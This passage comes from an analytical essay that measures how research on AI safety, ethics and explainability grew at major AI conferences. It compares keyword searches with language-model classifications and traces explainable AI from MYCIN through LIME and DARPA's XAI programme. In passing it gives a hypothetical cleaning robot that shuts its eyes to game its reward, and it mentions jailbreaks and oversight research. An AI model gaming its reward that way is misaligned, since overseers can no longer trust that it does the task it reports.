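Avelar and colleagues then trained a classifier on their labelled papers and ran it on the same conference titles. The table compares the two methods, using the average of each conference's yearly figures.

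| Conference | Keyword matches, 2006–11 | Keyword matches, 2012–17 | Matches per 100 titles, 2006–11 | Matches per 100 titles, 2012–17 | Classifier's share of titles, 2006–11 | Classifier's share of titles, 2012–17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI | 16 | 34 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| IJCAI | 7 | 24 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| NeurIPS | 2 | 11 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| ICML | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
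| ICRA | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| IROS | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 1.1% | 1.3% |

The two methods agree that ethics did not lose ground at the four AI and machine-learning conferences, but they disagree about robotics. Keyword matches at the robotics conferences ICRA and IROS fell from 20 to 4, the only absolute decline in the conference data, while the classifier shows a slight rise in share. The keyword counts are so small that a few titles containing "law" could account for much of the drop, because roboticists call the rule a controller follows a "control law". The manual check should have removed such titles, but it evidently missed some in the journals. This is too little evidence to conclude that roboticists lost interest in ethics.

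The classifier labelled about 3.5 percent of IJCAI titles as ethics-related in the 1980s, but only about 0.9 percent in the 2000s. If that decline was real, it happened before deep learning became dominant, and the share partly recovered after 2012.

There are good reasons to doubt that it was real. A simpler model that Avelar and colleagues trained on the same papers treated "AI", "human" and "machine" as signs of ethics, and older titles may have used such general words more often. The classifier flagged a paper called "Logic Programing in Artificial Intelligence". The data contained only four AAAI titles for 2000, and the classifier flagged one of them, a paper about slag foaming in electric furnaces. Its results for AAAI abstracts, unlike those for titles, trend downward in the most recent years. Neither method is good enough to detect a change of a fraction of a percentage point.

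### Technical safety under other names

A bigger problem for measuring safety research is that the keywords target a different subject. The list omits "safe", "safety", "robust", "adversarial", "interpretable", "explain", "alignment" and even "fairness". It does include "privacy" and "security", which bring in many papers on databases and networks. The classifier has the same problem, since its makers trained it to find ethics. When it flagged "Enhanced manipulator's safety with artificial pneumatic muscle", they judged the title unrelated to ethics, though making a robot arm safer is a kind of safety research.

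*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) covers the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008 and 2009, before the boom, and in 2018 and 2019, well into it. (Two of the earlier papers date from 2010.) Its list of titles shows that 12 of the 53 later papers concern adversarial examples or closely related kinds of robustness, and that none of the 47 earlier ones does.

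Of those 12 titles, only "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" contains a word on the ethics list. Among the earlier titles, only "Privacy-preserving logistic regression" does. A keyword search of these 100 titles would therefore have found one match in each period, even though a branch of robustness research had appeared in between.

Adding "robust" to the list would not have solved the problem. One of the most cited papers of 2008 is about "robust features", but it presents a method for helping networks learn useful representations of images from partly corrupted inputs, which is capabilities research by most definitions.

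The rise from 0 to 12 is too large to be chance. Papers on popular topics are cited more, however, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of all papers at these conferences were about robustness. The research was mostly about image classifiers, so the rise doesn't show growth in narrow safety either. None of the 100 titles mentions alignment, human oversight or interpretability.

### Needs and harms in the most cited papers

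Birhane and colleagues mainly studied the values that machine-learning researchers express. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and marked the more than 3,500 sentences that presented some quality of the research as desirable. They also scored each paper on two four-point scales. The first ran from mentioning no societal need to rigorously explaining how the research would meet one. The second ran from mentioning no possible harm to deepening the reader's understanding of it. Two people independently scored 40 percent of the papers. Their agreement on the two scales was substantial, at 0.60 and 0.79 on a measure where 1 is perfect.

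Performance was the most common value, present in 96 percent of the papers. Only 32 percent mentioned a societal need, and most of those only stated it. Two papers mentioned possible harm, one on detecting fake news written by language models and one introducing SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding.

These percentages combine the two periods, but the appendix gives a score for each paper, so it is possible to separate them.

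| | 2008–2010 (47 papers) | 2018–2019 (53 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| State a societal need | 12 (26%) | 16 (30%) |
| Also explain how the work would help to meet it | 7 (15%) | 5 (9%) |
| Mention possible harm | 0 | 2 (4%) |
| Concern adversarial or related robustness (by title) | 0 | 12 (23%) |

The individual scores add up to 28 papers that state a need, four fewer than in the published summary, so the figures are slightly uncertain. Even so, the two periods hardly differ. With samples this small, the increase from 26 to 30 percent could easily be due to chance, and so could the decrease among papers that explained the connection.

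The small increase also depends on robustness research. Of the 12 robustness papers, 7 state a societal need, compared with 9 of the other 41 later papers. That is 22 percent, slightly lower than a decade before. The typical influential machine learning paper therefore addressed its effects on society no more in 2018 than in 2008, and probably no less.

The fraction of papers with at least one author at a company rose from 24 percent to 55 percent, and the fraction with an author at a large technology company rose from 13 to 47 percent. Birhane and colleagues think this partly explains why performance and efficiency dominate. Their data can't settle the point, because mentions of needs and harms were just as rare in the earlier papers, far fewer of which had company authors.

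Whether a paper mentions harm doesn't reliably show whether it makes AI safer. These scores are direct evidence of how researchers justified their work, but only indirect evidence of what the work was. They are mainly useful as evidence against the idea that the most influential machine learning papers were more socially conscious before deep learning.

### Workshops, an agenda and two new conferences

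Counts of main conference papers exclude workshops, which are one- or two-day meetings attached to a conference that have their own organisers and accept unfinished work more readily. Several new workshops appeared between 2014 and 2016, and two full conferences followed in 2018.

| First held | Event | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning | Workshop at NeurIPS, Montreal |
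| January 2015 | AI and Ethics | Workshop at AAAI, Austin |
| June 2016 | Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild | Workshop at ICML, New York |
| June 2016 | Human Interpretability in Machine Learning | Workshop at ICML, New York |
| February 2018 | AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) | Conference held alongside AAAI, New Orleans |
| February 2018 | Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (now FAccT) | Separate conference, New York |

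Before the boom, small groups were already doing some of what people later called AI safety research, under other names. AAAI held a symposium on machine ethics in 2005. NeurIPS hosted a workshop in 2006 on what happens when the data a system receives in use differ from its training data, and another in 2007 on machine learning in adversarial settings, mainly spam and network intrusion. "Near zero" therefore describes the visibility of this work at the main conferences better than the amount of it.

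June 2016 was also the month in which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley released "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". It is an agenda rather than a report of results. The authors wanted to show that worries about accidents with advanced AI could become ordinary machine-learning research, and they explained five problems with the example of a cleaning robot:

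- The robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster, and nobody told it that vases matter (negative side effects).
- If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might shut its eyes (reward hacking).
- People can't check every decision it makes, so it has to learn from occasional feedback (scalable oversight).
- It should experiment with mopping strategies, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration).
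- Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

The paper gave researchers a shared vocabulary, and "AI safety" became a more respectable name for work in mainstream machine learning. But much of its material came from existing fields, which it cited at length. Distributional shift, for example, had already been the subject of the 2006 workshop. When older work gets a new label, counting by that label exaggerates how much the work has grown. The ethics keywords can understate the growth, because neither the paper's title nor the names of its five problems contain a word on the list.

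### Attention or separation

Prates and colleagues anticipated the objection that the workshops showed greater interest. They replied that ethical issues had still not reached the main tracks of the leading conferences, and suggested giving the subject dedicated tracks there. On this view, a separate venue can isolate a subject, because people who care about fairness attend it and everyone else carries on as before.

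Ethics papers at the four main AI and machine-learning conferences increased as new venues opened, from 7 keyword matches in 2014, when the first fairness workshop met, to 23 in 2017. This suggests that the new venues weren't drawing work away from the main conferences. Workshops of this kind usually let authors publish the same work at a conference later, so they can add papers to the main tracks as well as take them away. AIES and FAccT had not yet met by the end of 2017, so they can't explain the low numbers up to then. The AI Index count includes their first two years and shows growth since 2015, although an overall increase could hide a small dip at the end.

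The new venues are therefore better evidence that attention rose than that it fell. Because of them, counts of main-conference papers understate the growth of ethics research from 2014 onwards, and by a growing amount after 2018, when researchers could choose a full conference on their subject.

The charge of separation is better supported when it comes to influence. Ethics gained its own conferences but remained at 1 or 2 percent of papers at AAAI and IJCAI and well below 1 percent at NeurIPS and ICML, where the most cited papers almost never discussed harm. Adversarial robustness did not need a separate conference because it offered what the main conferences already rewarded, such as new algorithms, proofs and scores to beat.

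## Conference papers since 2019

Narrow safety's share of papers at the main AI conferences has almost certainly risen a great deal since 2019, while broad safety's share has risen much less and may have slipped since 2023. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts responsible AI at about 8 percent of accepted papers and reports that this share has been flat since 2019. A conference tracker released the same year puts narrow safety at 0.3 percent in 2019 and 8.3 percent in 2026. The trends differ mostly because the two counts use different definitions. Responsible AI consists largely of subjects that were well established by 2019, such as fairness, privacy and explanation, and narrow safety began as a very small part of it.

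### Responsible AI

Stanford HAI's AI Index team searched for keywords in papers from four general AI conferences (AAAI, ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR) and two ethics conferences (AIES and FAccT). A matching paper counts under one or more of the category's four headings, such as "security and safety". According to the appendix of the team's report, people checked the papers that matched the most ambiguous words, such as "bias", and a language model checked the titles and abstracts of the rest.

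The count rose every year, from 329 papers in 2019 to 1,521 in 2025. The claim of a flat share needs more checking, because the report prints exact shares only for 2025: 8.0 percent at AAAI and NeurIPS, 7.7 percent at ICML and 7.6 percent at ICLR. For earlier years, the number of accepted papers comes from *Whose Safety?*, a study by Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro that covers the same six conferences and four others from 2020 to 2025. Dividing the AI Index's counts by those totals gives the shares below.

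| Year | Responsible AI papers | Share of accepted papers | Security and safety | Transparency and explainability | Last two together, as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 489 | 9.0% | 168 | 134 | 5.6% |
| 2021 | 644 | 10.3% | 215 | 189 | 6.5% |
| 2022 | 696 | 10.5% | 285 | 231 | 7.8% |
| 2023 | 992 | 11.6% | 276 | 393 | 7.8% |
| 2024 | 1,278 | 10.9% | 521 | 355 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 1,521 | 9.5% | 641 | 405 | 6.6% |

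These shares are above 8 percent because they include AIES and FAccT, where more than half the papers match. The totals come from a different study, but multiplying them by the six conferences' published shares for 2025 gives 1,482 papers, within 3 percent of the AI Index's count.

The share of accepted papers that were about responsible AI rose until 2023 and then fell, ending half a percentage point above its 2020 level. This decline is the clearest in the recent conference data. Between 2023 and 2025, responsible AI papers increased by 53 percent, while total accepted papers increased by 86 percent.

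Some of the fall may be an artifact of the data. AAAI's share dropped from around 13 percent to 8 percent in a single year, as its responsible AI papers fell from about 330 to 255 while the conference grew by a quarter. In the AI Index's figures by country, the United States count fell by exactly half, from 788 papers in 2024 to 394 in 2025, although the total for all countries rose by 19 percent. Stanford HAI attributes the reversal to China's lead in AI publishing generally, but that lead developed over many years. A change in how the team collected papers or matched authors to countries seems at least as likely. If AAAI had stayed at 13 percent, the overall share in 2025 would have been about 10.5 percent, still lower than in 2023.

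### Narrow safety

The tracker's creators used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. Each paper went into one of four classes: AI safety (limited to frontier systems and misalignment), reliability and XAI, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities.

Silva and Oduro sorted 69,290 papers into nearly the same four classes. The papers come from ten conferences, including three on language processing (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL) and EAAMO, a small conference on equity and access. The last column of the table gives Silva and Oduro's results.

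| Year | Accepted papers (tracker) | Safety papers (tracker) | Safety share (tracker) | Safety share (Silva and Oduro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | – |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 0.7% (2021–22) |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | 0.7% (2021–22) |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 6.4% |
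| 2026 | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | – |

The tracker's 2026 figures do not yet include NeurIPS, which meets in December. The tracker's creators found similar safety shares at all three conferences, so adding NeurIPS will probably change the share very little, but it will raise the number of safety papers well above 999.

Both counts grew slowly until 2023 and jumped in 2024. Papers started in response to ChatGPT would typically have reached conferences in late 2023 or 2024. The timing suggests that the success of language models drew researchers to narrow safety, which is the opposite of what the claim of neglect implies.

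In Silva and Oduro's count, ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 but stayed between 5 and 7 percent of accepted papers, because the total also grew quickly. Safety overtook ethics in 2025, with 1,282 papers, but its rise did not come from a shrinking ethics literature.

Narrow safety research also grew faster than capabilities research at these conferences. In the tracker's data, safety papers multiplied 83-fold between 2019 and 2025, while all other papers multiplied 4.3-fold. Capabilities papers could have matched the 83-fold growth only if they numbered fewer than 140 in 2019, about 5 percent of that year's papers. That share is not credible for conferences that focus mainly on better learning methods. The absolute gap still widened, since the conferences accepted about 8,800 more non-safety papers in 2025 than in 2019, but only 735 more safety papers.

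### How far to trust the 13-fold and 25-fold rises

The tracker's safety share rose 25-fold from 2019 to 2026, but the 2019 figure is based on nine papers. If the language model missed another nine that year, the rise is about 12-fold. The increase from 1.5 percent in 2023 to 8.3 percent in 2026 starts from 101 papers, so a few mistakes would change it much less.

Silva and Oduro report a 13-fold rise in share from 2020 to 2025, and their method makes it possible to see where that number comes from. They classified papers in two stages:

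- In the first, a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek assigned every paper to a class on the basis of its title and abstract. When unsure, it was supposed to choose ethics or safety, so that the second stage could correct the error. It put 3,172 papers in safety and 5,202 in ethics.
- In the second, a related DeepSeek model read those abstracts again with much longer instructions. It rated whether safety or ethics was a side note, a goal equal to others, or the primary goal. Silva and Oduro dropped the papers where it was only a side note, which left 2,182 on safety and 4,226 on ethics.

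They then ran both stages on samples with a second model, Google's Gemma 4. The two models agreed on 98 percent of first-stage decisions about whether to keep a paper, with a kappa of 0.89 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). On whether a paper's concern with safety or ethics was more than a side note, the models agreed 85 percent of the time, but kappa was only 0.46. Kappa can look low when one answer is much more common than the other, as it was here. A measure less sensitive to this problem gave 0.79.

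One of the two authors also read the abstracts on which the models disagreed. In the first stage, the author agreed with the DeepSeek model in only 12 of 30 cases, and all 18 errors were papers the model should have dropped. In the second stage, the author agreed with it in 29 of 34. These checks are useful, but they were done by one person who helped write the definitions, and they miss any papers that both models got wrong.

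The second stage greatly affects the measured growth. Silva and Oduro say that safety's share after the first stage was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher than the final share in every year, so it must have risen three- to fourfold, from 2–2.5 percent in 2020 to around 8 percent in 2025. They take the steady gap between the two shares as evidence that the lenient first stage didn't create the trend. That is a good argument for the rise of about six percentage points, which appears at both stages, but not for the 13-fold increase, which depends on the least reliable label in the study.

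The tracker's close match with Silva and Oduro's results is also weaker confirmation than it looks. Both used DeepSeek models, almost identical class names, and many of the same papers. Even so, the tracker's largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022 was adversarial robustness, whereas more than half of the 2020 papers that Silva and Oduro classed as safety were about understanding how models work. Two counts can produce similar shares from rather different sets of papers, especially when each set has only a few dozen.

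### The same papers under a broader definition

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) defines safety more broadly, to include all robustness and interpretability work. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025 at twelve conferences, though the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML were not yet available. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to select the matching papers that were mainly about safety or ethics. This left 6,442 papers.

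The keyword search needed this second step because it had a false-positive rate of 41 percent in a test on 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled by hand. It found 91 percent of the safety papers in the test, but that figure is probably too high, because Roytburg and Miller took those papers from the same surveys as the keywords. In a sample of 120 decisions from the second step, the language model's answers matched those of each of two human readers more than 90 percent of the time.

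Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 of these papers to their own collection and compared the labels. The table shows how their first-stage model classified the papers in each of Roytburg and Miller's categories.

| Roytburg and Miller's category | Matched papers | Ethics | Narrow safety | Reliability and XAI | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
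| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

The two studies' results for ethics mostly match, but only 27 percent of the broad-safety papers count as narrow safety. The true overlap is probably even smaller, because the comparison uses the lenient first stage.

Definitions account for only part of the difference. The 31 percent in the reliability class are papers on subjects such as robust image recognition, which one study deliberately includes in safety and the other deliberately excludes. Silva and Oduro's model classified another 32 percent as general machine learning, with no safety focus. They say that such papers use safety vocabulary in another sense, and give the example of conservative reinforcement learning, in which a system avoids actions that its training data do not cover. Some of this work could reasonably count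 as safety research under the broad definition, and one model or the other probably misclassified some of it.

This disagreement isn't visible in the totals. Roytburg and Miller classified 5.9 percent of papers at AAAI, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS as safety or ethics, and Silva and Oduro classified 6.2 percent that way. But of the matched NeurIPS papers that Roytburg and Miller had included, Silva and Oduro's model classified only 37 percent as either safety or ethics. Researchers whose total is close to another study's should therefore check whether both studies counted the same papers.

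### Growth by reclassification

Some of the growth in narrow safety comes from a classification rule. Silva and Oduro class work on adversarial robustness as reliability when the system is a narrow vision model, and as safety when it is a language model or an agent. Suppose researchers publish 100 papers on adversarial attacks in 2020, 90 on image classifiers and 10 on language models, and another 100 in 2025 with the proportions reversed. The number of these papers counted as narrow safety would rise from 10 to 90, even though the amount of robustness research had not changed.

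The robustness papers in Birhane and colleagues' sample from 2018 and 2019 were mostly about image classifiers, so most of them don't count as safety research under Silva and Oduro's rule. This is one reason narrow safety appears almost absent in 2020, even though robustness was then among the most prominent subjects in machine learning.

Other rules have a similar effect. Methods for training on private data count as ethics, but attacks that extract private data from a language model count as safety. After-the-fact explanations of a narrow model's outputs count as reliability, while research that gives general insight into how models represent information or reason counts as safety. As the field moved to language models, researchers' papers could move from one class to another even if their interests stayed the same.

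Silva and Oduro have a good reason for the rule. They wanted to use the definition of safety in AI developers' own risk frameworks and to avoid counting every improvement in reliability as safety. A method that helps a classifier cope with blurry photographs does little about misuse or loss of control. Attacks on language models matter more for those risks because the models can write malicious code or act on a user's behalf. So the reclassified papers are labelled correctly. Narrow safety did gain relevant research, but some of the people and methods came from work on a related problem.

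A rough calculation shows that robustness cannot explain the whole rise. Silva and Oduro say that robustness, defences, alignment training, safeguards and evaluations together grew from 18 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 60 percent in 2025. Removing all of these, including the many that are clearly new work, leaves about 28 papers in 2020 and 510 in 2025. Their share of accepted papers still rose about sixfold, from 0.4 to 2.5 percent. Most of the remaining papers concern interpretability, and the rule about explanations may have led to some of those being reclassified too, so sixfold is not a strict minimum. But reclassification alone would have to account for several hundred papers a year to remove the trend.

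### What the AI Index's keywords miss

A keyword list can make a growing subject look flat if researchers adopt words that aren't on it. The AI Index's list, which Stanford HAI prints in full, includes "safety", "red teaming", "attacks" and "interpretability", but not "alignment", "jailbreak", "robustness" or "human feedback", which are all common in current safety papers.

The missing words matter less than they first seem to. A paper on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, will usually mention attacks or safety as well. The search picked up the surge after ChatGPT, as the security and safety count nearly doubled in 2024, from 276 papers to 521. Papers on alignment training and on overseeing capable systems are easier to miss, because an abstract can describe how to train a model on people's preferences without using any word on the list. These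 two topics make up about 27 percent of the tracker's safety papers. If the AI Index's search missed all of them, its 2025 share at the general conferences would be too low by about 1.6 percentage points.

Like the gaps in the keyword list, Silva and Oduro's results suggest that the search missed some relevant papers. Silva and Oduro classified 6.4 percent of papers at the 2025 machine-learning and language conferences as safety and 4.2 percent as ethics, or 10.6 percent together. Language conferences publish more of both, but after adjusting for that, the combined share at the four machine-learning conferences is still about 9 percent. The AI Index found about 8 percent there, even though its category also includes explainability research, which Silva and Oduro left out. The comparison is rough because the two studies define ethics differently.

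The list also counts some papers that it shouldn't. "Causality" and "causal reasoning" count under transparency, though many papers on causality are about statistics and not about explaining an AI system. "Fraud detection" counts under security, but often just means applying machine learning to banking. The language model that checked the matches should have removed some of these papers. Any that remain would have inflated the counts for both early and later years, whereas the missing words mainly reduce the later counts. The AI Index therefore probably understates growth since 2022.

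### The trend in broad safety

The best test of broad safety would add the reliability and XAI class to narrow safety for each year, so that papers on attacks against image classifiers would count as well as those on attacks against chatbots. Silva and Oduro give no yearly totals for that class, but plan to release their labels once a conference or journal accepts the paper. The tracker's creators have already published their data, which cover the same class at three conferences since 2019, so anyone could count the papers.

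As a substitute, the AI Index has headings for security and safety and for transparency and explainability, which together cover most of broad safety. Their combined share of accepted papers was 5.6 percent in 2020, 7.8 percent in both 2022 and 2023, and 6.6 percent in 2025. Papers under both headings count twice, so the true shares are a little lower. The largest plausible correction for missing alignment papers would raise the 2025 share to about 8 percent and leave the 2020 share almost unchanged.

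On this evidence, the share of papers on broad safety rose by between a fifth and a half from 2020 to 2025, while the conferences tripled in size. This is far less than a 13-fold rise and resembles the moderate growth ETO found across the whole research literature using its broad definition. The trend after 2023 is unclear, because the uncorrected figures fall by more than a percentage point while the corrected ones are roughly level.

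Narrow safety's large gain made up for slower growth in the rest of broad safety, so broad safety as a whole gained modestly. Narrow safety was a small part of broad safety in 2020 and a large part by 2025. Research on making ordinary AI systems robust and explainable has probably lost share at these conferences, though the number of such papers may still have risen. Someone who cares mainly about the reliability of medical or industrial AI could therefore see a relative decline at the same conferences.

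### New venues, tracks and workshops

New conferences on safety and ethics have continued to appear since 2019. EAAMO has published papers since 2021 but remains tiny, with 106 papers in Silva and Oduro's data, only 15 of them from 2025. The conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) began in 2023. Of the 130 SaTML papers Roytburg and Miller found, 112 were about safety or ethics. They wrote their study for an even newer conference, which the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) holds to bring safety and ethics together.

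General conferences have also added categories for safety research. AAAI added a special track on AI alignment. Conferences ask authors to choose a subject area when they submit a paper, and *2026 06 17 ai cv top conference paper distribution* (2026), a blogger's tally of official categories, lists an area called "alignment, fairness, safety, privacy, and societal considerations". Such an area helps papers reach reviewers who know the subject, which may improve their chances of acceptance. But it is a poor measure of safety research because it combines subjects that have grown at very different rates. Organisers also rename and divide areas, so an apparent jump may only reflect a change to the submission form.

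Separate venues have had little effect on counts of narrowly defined safety papers. About 97 percent of Silva and Oduro's safety papers appeared at the machine-learning and language conferences. Silva and Oduro left out SaTML, but adding all 112 relevant papers from it, many of them on security or privacy, would raise their safety total by at most 5 percent. Ethics research depends more on its own conferences, but the share of ethics papers at FAccT, AIES and EAAMO fell from 40 percent in 2020–2022 to 32 percent in 2023–2025. By 2025 ethics papers were appearing in the main tracks of the leading conferences, as Prates and colleagues had wanted, and nearly all safety papers were there too.

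AI safety and AI ethics share conferences more than they share authors. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 people with at least two papers in their collection and found that 83 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. A chain of five or fewer co-authorships connected 17 percent of the pairs made up of a safety author and an ethics author, compared with 21.5 percent when they shuffled the field labels at random. They call this a schism, but 51 percent of the same authors had used keywords from both fields, so the division is probably less sharp than that word implies. Even a partial division is a reason to be careful with a category like responsible AI, because its total can stay level while one community overtakes the other.

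Workshops have multiplied too, and all of the recent counts exclude them. ICLR's *Downloads 2026* (2026) lists 40 events, including workshops on the safety and security of agents, on fairness in alignment methods, and on monitoring models as conditions change. The counts also exclude preprints, company reports and forum posts. Some of the growth at conferences could therefore come from existing safety researchers who have begun submitting their work for peer review, but this is unlikely to be the main cause, because most of the tracker's safety papers now come from researchers with no visible link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder.

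## Explainable AI and early interpretability research

The evidence mostly suggests that deep learning did not displace research on explaining AI systems, though this was the part of safety research it was most likely to displace, because older systems could print their reasoning and neural networks can't. Research on explaining expert systems had lost much of its subject matter well before 2012, and research on explaining machine learning grew quickly from 2016. However, the new explanations are of a different kind and are harder to trust.

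### Explanation before deep learning

MYCIN, a medical expert system from the 1970s, used several hundred rules. Under one of them, roughly, an organism that was gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow without oxygen was probably Bacteroides. To identify an organism, the program searched for rules that ended in an identification, checked their conditions against the facts already entered, and prompted the doctor to enter any missing facts.

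A doctor who didn't see the point of a question could type "why". The program then displayed the rule it was working on, the conditions already met, and the conclusion that a suitable answer would allow. Typing "why" again showed the rule that needed this conclusion, one step closer to the overall goal. Typing "how" listed the rules and facts behind a conclusion. These features took little extra code, because the program had to keep track of its rules anyway. The explanations were also accurate by construction, because they were drawn from a record of the computation itself.

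An accurate trace could still be unhelpful. One MYCIN rule advised against giving tetracycline to young children. A trace could repeat the rule, but the program did not include the reason, which is that the drug stains growing teeth. William Clancey found such gaps when he tried to use the rules to teach medical students. Gunning and Aha concede in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) that the early explanations "fell short of user needs", and that summarising a system's inner workings is not the same as explaining it.

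Explanation research lost prominence along with expert systems, which were expensive to build and too brittle for real-world use. Most of the methods that replaced them were opaque. Gunning's 2016 call for proposals lists deep learning alongside support vector machines, random forests, probabilistic graphical models and reinforcement learning, all of which were in use long before 2012. A random forest, for example, combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees, so a person can read any one tree but can't follow the combined result. Deep learning therefore mostly replaced methods that also couldn't produce a readable trace of how they reached a result.

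Some research on explanation continued through this period. Gunning's call cites work from 1991, 1994, 2002 and 2004, and the 2004 paper, about a military training game, coined the term "explainable AI". In the 1990s a few researchers extracted rules from neural networks, for instance by training a decision tree to imitate a network's answers. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reports that a review by Nunes and Jannach found 190 studies from 1990 to 2017 that presented an explanation technique or tool, or about seven a year. Without yearly figures, the total can't show whether output dipped before 2012, but it suggests there was no large field for deep learning to displace.

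### Looking inside image networks

Researchers began trying to see inside the new networks about a year after the ImageNet result. In late 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus traced the activity of single units in an image network back to the pixels that had caused it. Units in the early layers responded to edges and colours, while those in later layers responded to things like wheels or dogs' faces. Zeiler and Fergus also slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the network's confidence at each position. If the photograph showed a dog on a lawn and confidence fell sharply when the square covered the dog, the network was using the dog rather than the lawn to classify the image.

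"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), one of the founding works of interpretability, was also capabilities research. Its visualizations exposed flaws in the first layers of AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, and Zeiler and Fergus corrected them to build a more accurate network.

A few weeks later, Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman at Oxford introduced saliency maps for these networks. A saliency map shows, for each pixel, how much the network's score for an answer would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter or darker. The importance of pixel *i* is |∂S/∂xᵢ|, where S is the score for, say, "dog" and xᵢ is the pixel's brightness. Training a network already requires very similar calculations, so a map takes almost no extra work to produce. The most important pixels often form a rough outline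 of the dog. They also used a 2009 technique, an early form of feature visualisation, to generate images from scratch that a network would score as highly as possible for a given class.

### Explaining one decision

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, explains a single decision without looking inside the model. It makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's answer to each, and explains the decision with a simple formula fitted to those answers, with more weight on the copies closest to the original.

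As a made-up example, suppose a classifier gives an X-ray a 90 percent chance of showing pneumonia. The image contains a shadow on the lung and, in the corner, a metal marker that only one hospital uses. LIME covers these parts in every combination:

| Shadow | Marker | Model's output | Weight in the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | 0.90 | 1 |
| visible | covered | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| covered | visible | 0.40 | 0.5 |
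| covered | covered | 0.10 | 0.25 |

It then looks for a formula of the form a + b × shadow + c × marker, where "shadow" and "marker" are 1 if visible and 0 if covered. The best formula is the one with the smallest weighted sum of squared errors, which here is

−0.03 + 0.40 × shadow + 0.50 × marker.

The model gives more weight to the marker than to the shadow. It has probably learned that patients from that hospital tend to have pneumonia, and it could fail badly at other hospitals. A developer could discover this without knowing anything about how the model works internally.

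The formula is an approximation. It gives 0.87 for the original image instead of 0.90, and an impossible −0.03 when both parts are covered. No formula of this kind could fit exactly, because the shadow and marker together raise the output by more than the sum of their separate effects. The importances also depend on how the copies are weighted, and would be 0.35 and 0.45 if all four counted equally. A real image has dozens of parts, so LIME tries a random sample of the combinations, and two runs can give different explanations.

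Ribeiro and his co-authors tested whether such explanations help people spot a bad model. They deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and showed its results to 27 graduate students. Ten trusted the classifier before they saw the explanations, and three did afterwards.

### DARPA's programme

DARPA planned its XAI programme in 2015, according to XAITK, the website for the programme's software. Gunning issued the call for proposals on 10 August 2016, the research started in May 2017, and the programme ended in 2021.

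Gunning thought the problem was partly a result of AI's success, since the methods that worked best were the ones people could least follow. He wanted an analyst or a drone operator to be able to tell why a system had acted as it did, when it would fail and when to trust it. He called the tension between accuracy and explainability "inherent", but he wasn't asking for less accurate systems. The aim was a range of new methods, each easier to explain than existing ones of similar accuracy, from which later developers could choose. DARPA pursued three approaches:

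- Deep explanation modifies neural networks so that they learn features people can name, or trains a second network to describe the decisions of the first.
- Interpretable models are alternatives to neural networks that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules learned from data.
- Model induction treats any system as a sealed box and infers a simpler model from its answers, as LIME does.

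Gunning expected 8 to 12 development teams, each costing $800,000 to $2 million a year and combining specialists in machine learning and human-computer interaction. DARPA chose 11. Five worked on data analysis, three on autonomous systems and three on both. An additional team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. Oregon State University, which led one team, said the other universities chosen included Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Charles River Analytics, a company that built causal models of what drives a network's decisions, said its four-year contract was worth close to $8 million, or about $2 million a year, the top of Gunning's range.

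DARPA's *RDT&E Project Justification* of February 2018 and its 2019 successor give the programme's budget. Both also cover Assured Autonomy, an outgrowth of XAI that develops ways to guarantee the safety of systems that learn. The last two columns of the table compare these programmes with the part of DARPA's budget they belonged to, which also paid for work such as machine translation.

| Fiscal year | XAI ($ million) | Assured Autonomy ($ million) | Whole budget line ($ million) | XAI and Assured Autonomy as a share |
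|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 11.1 | – | 55.9 | 20% |
| 2018 | 17.4 | 15.7 | 69.2 | 48% |
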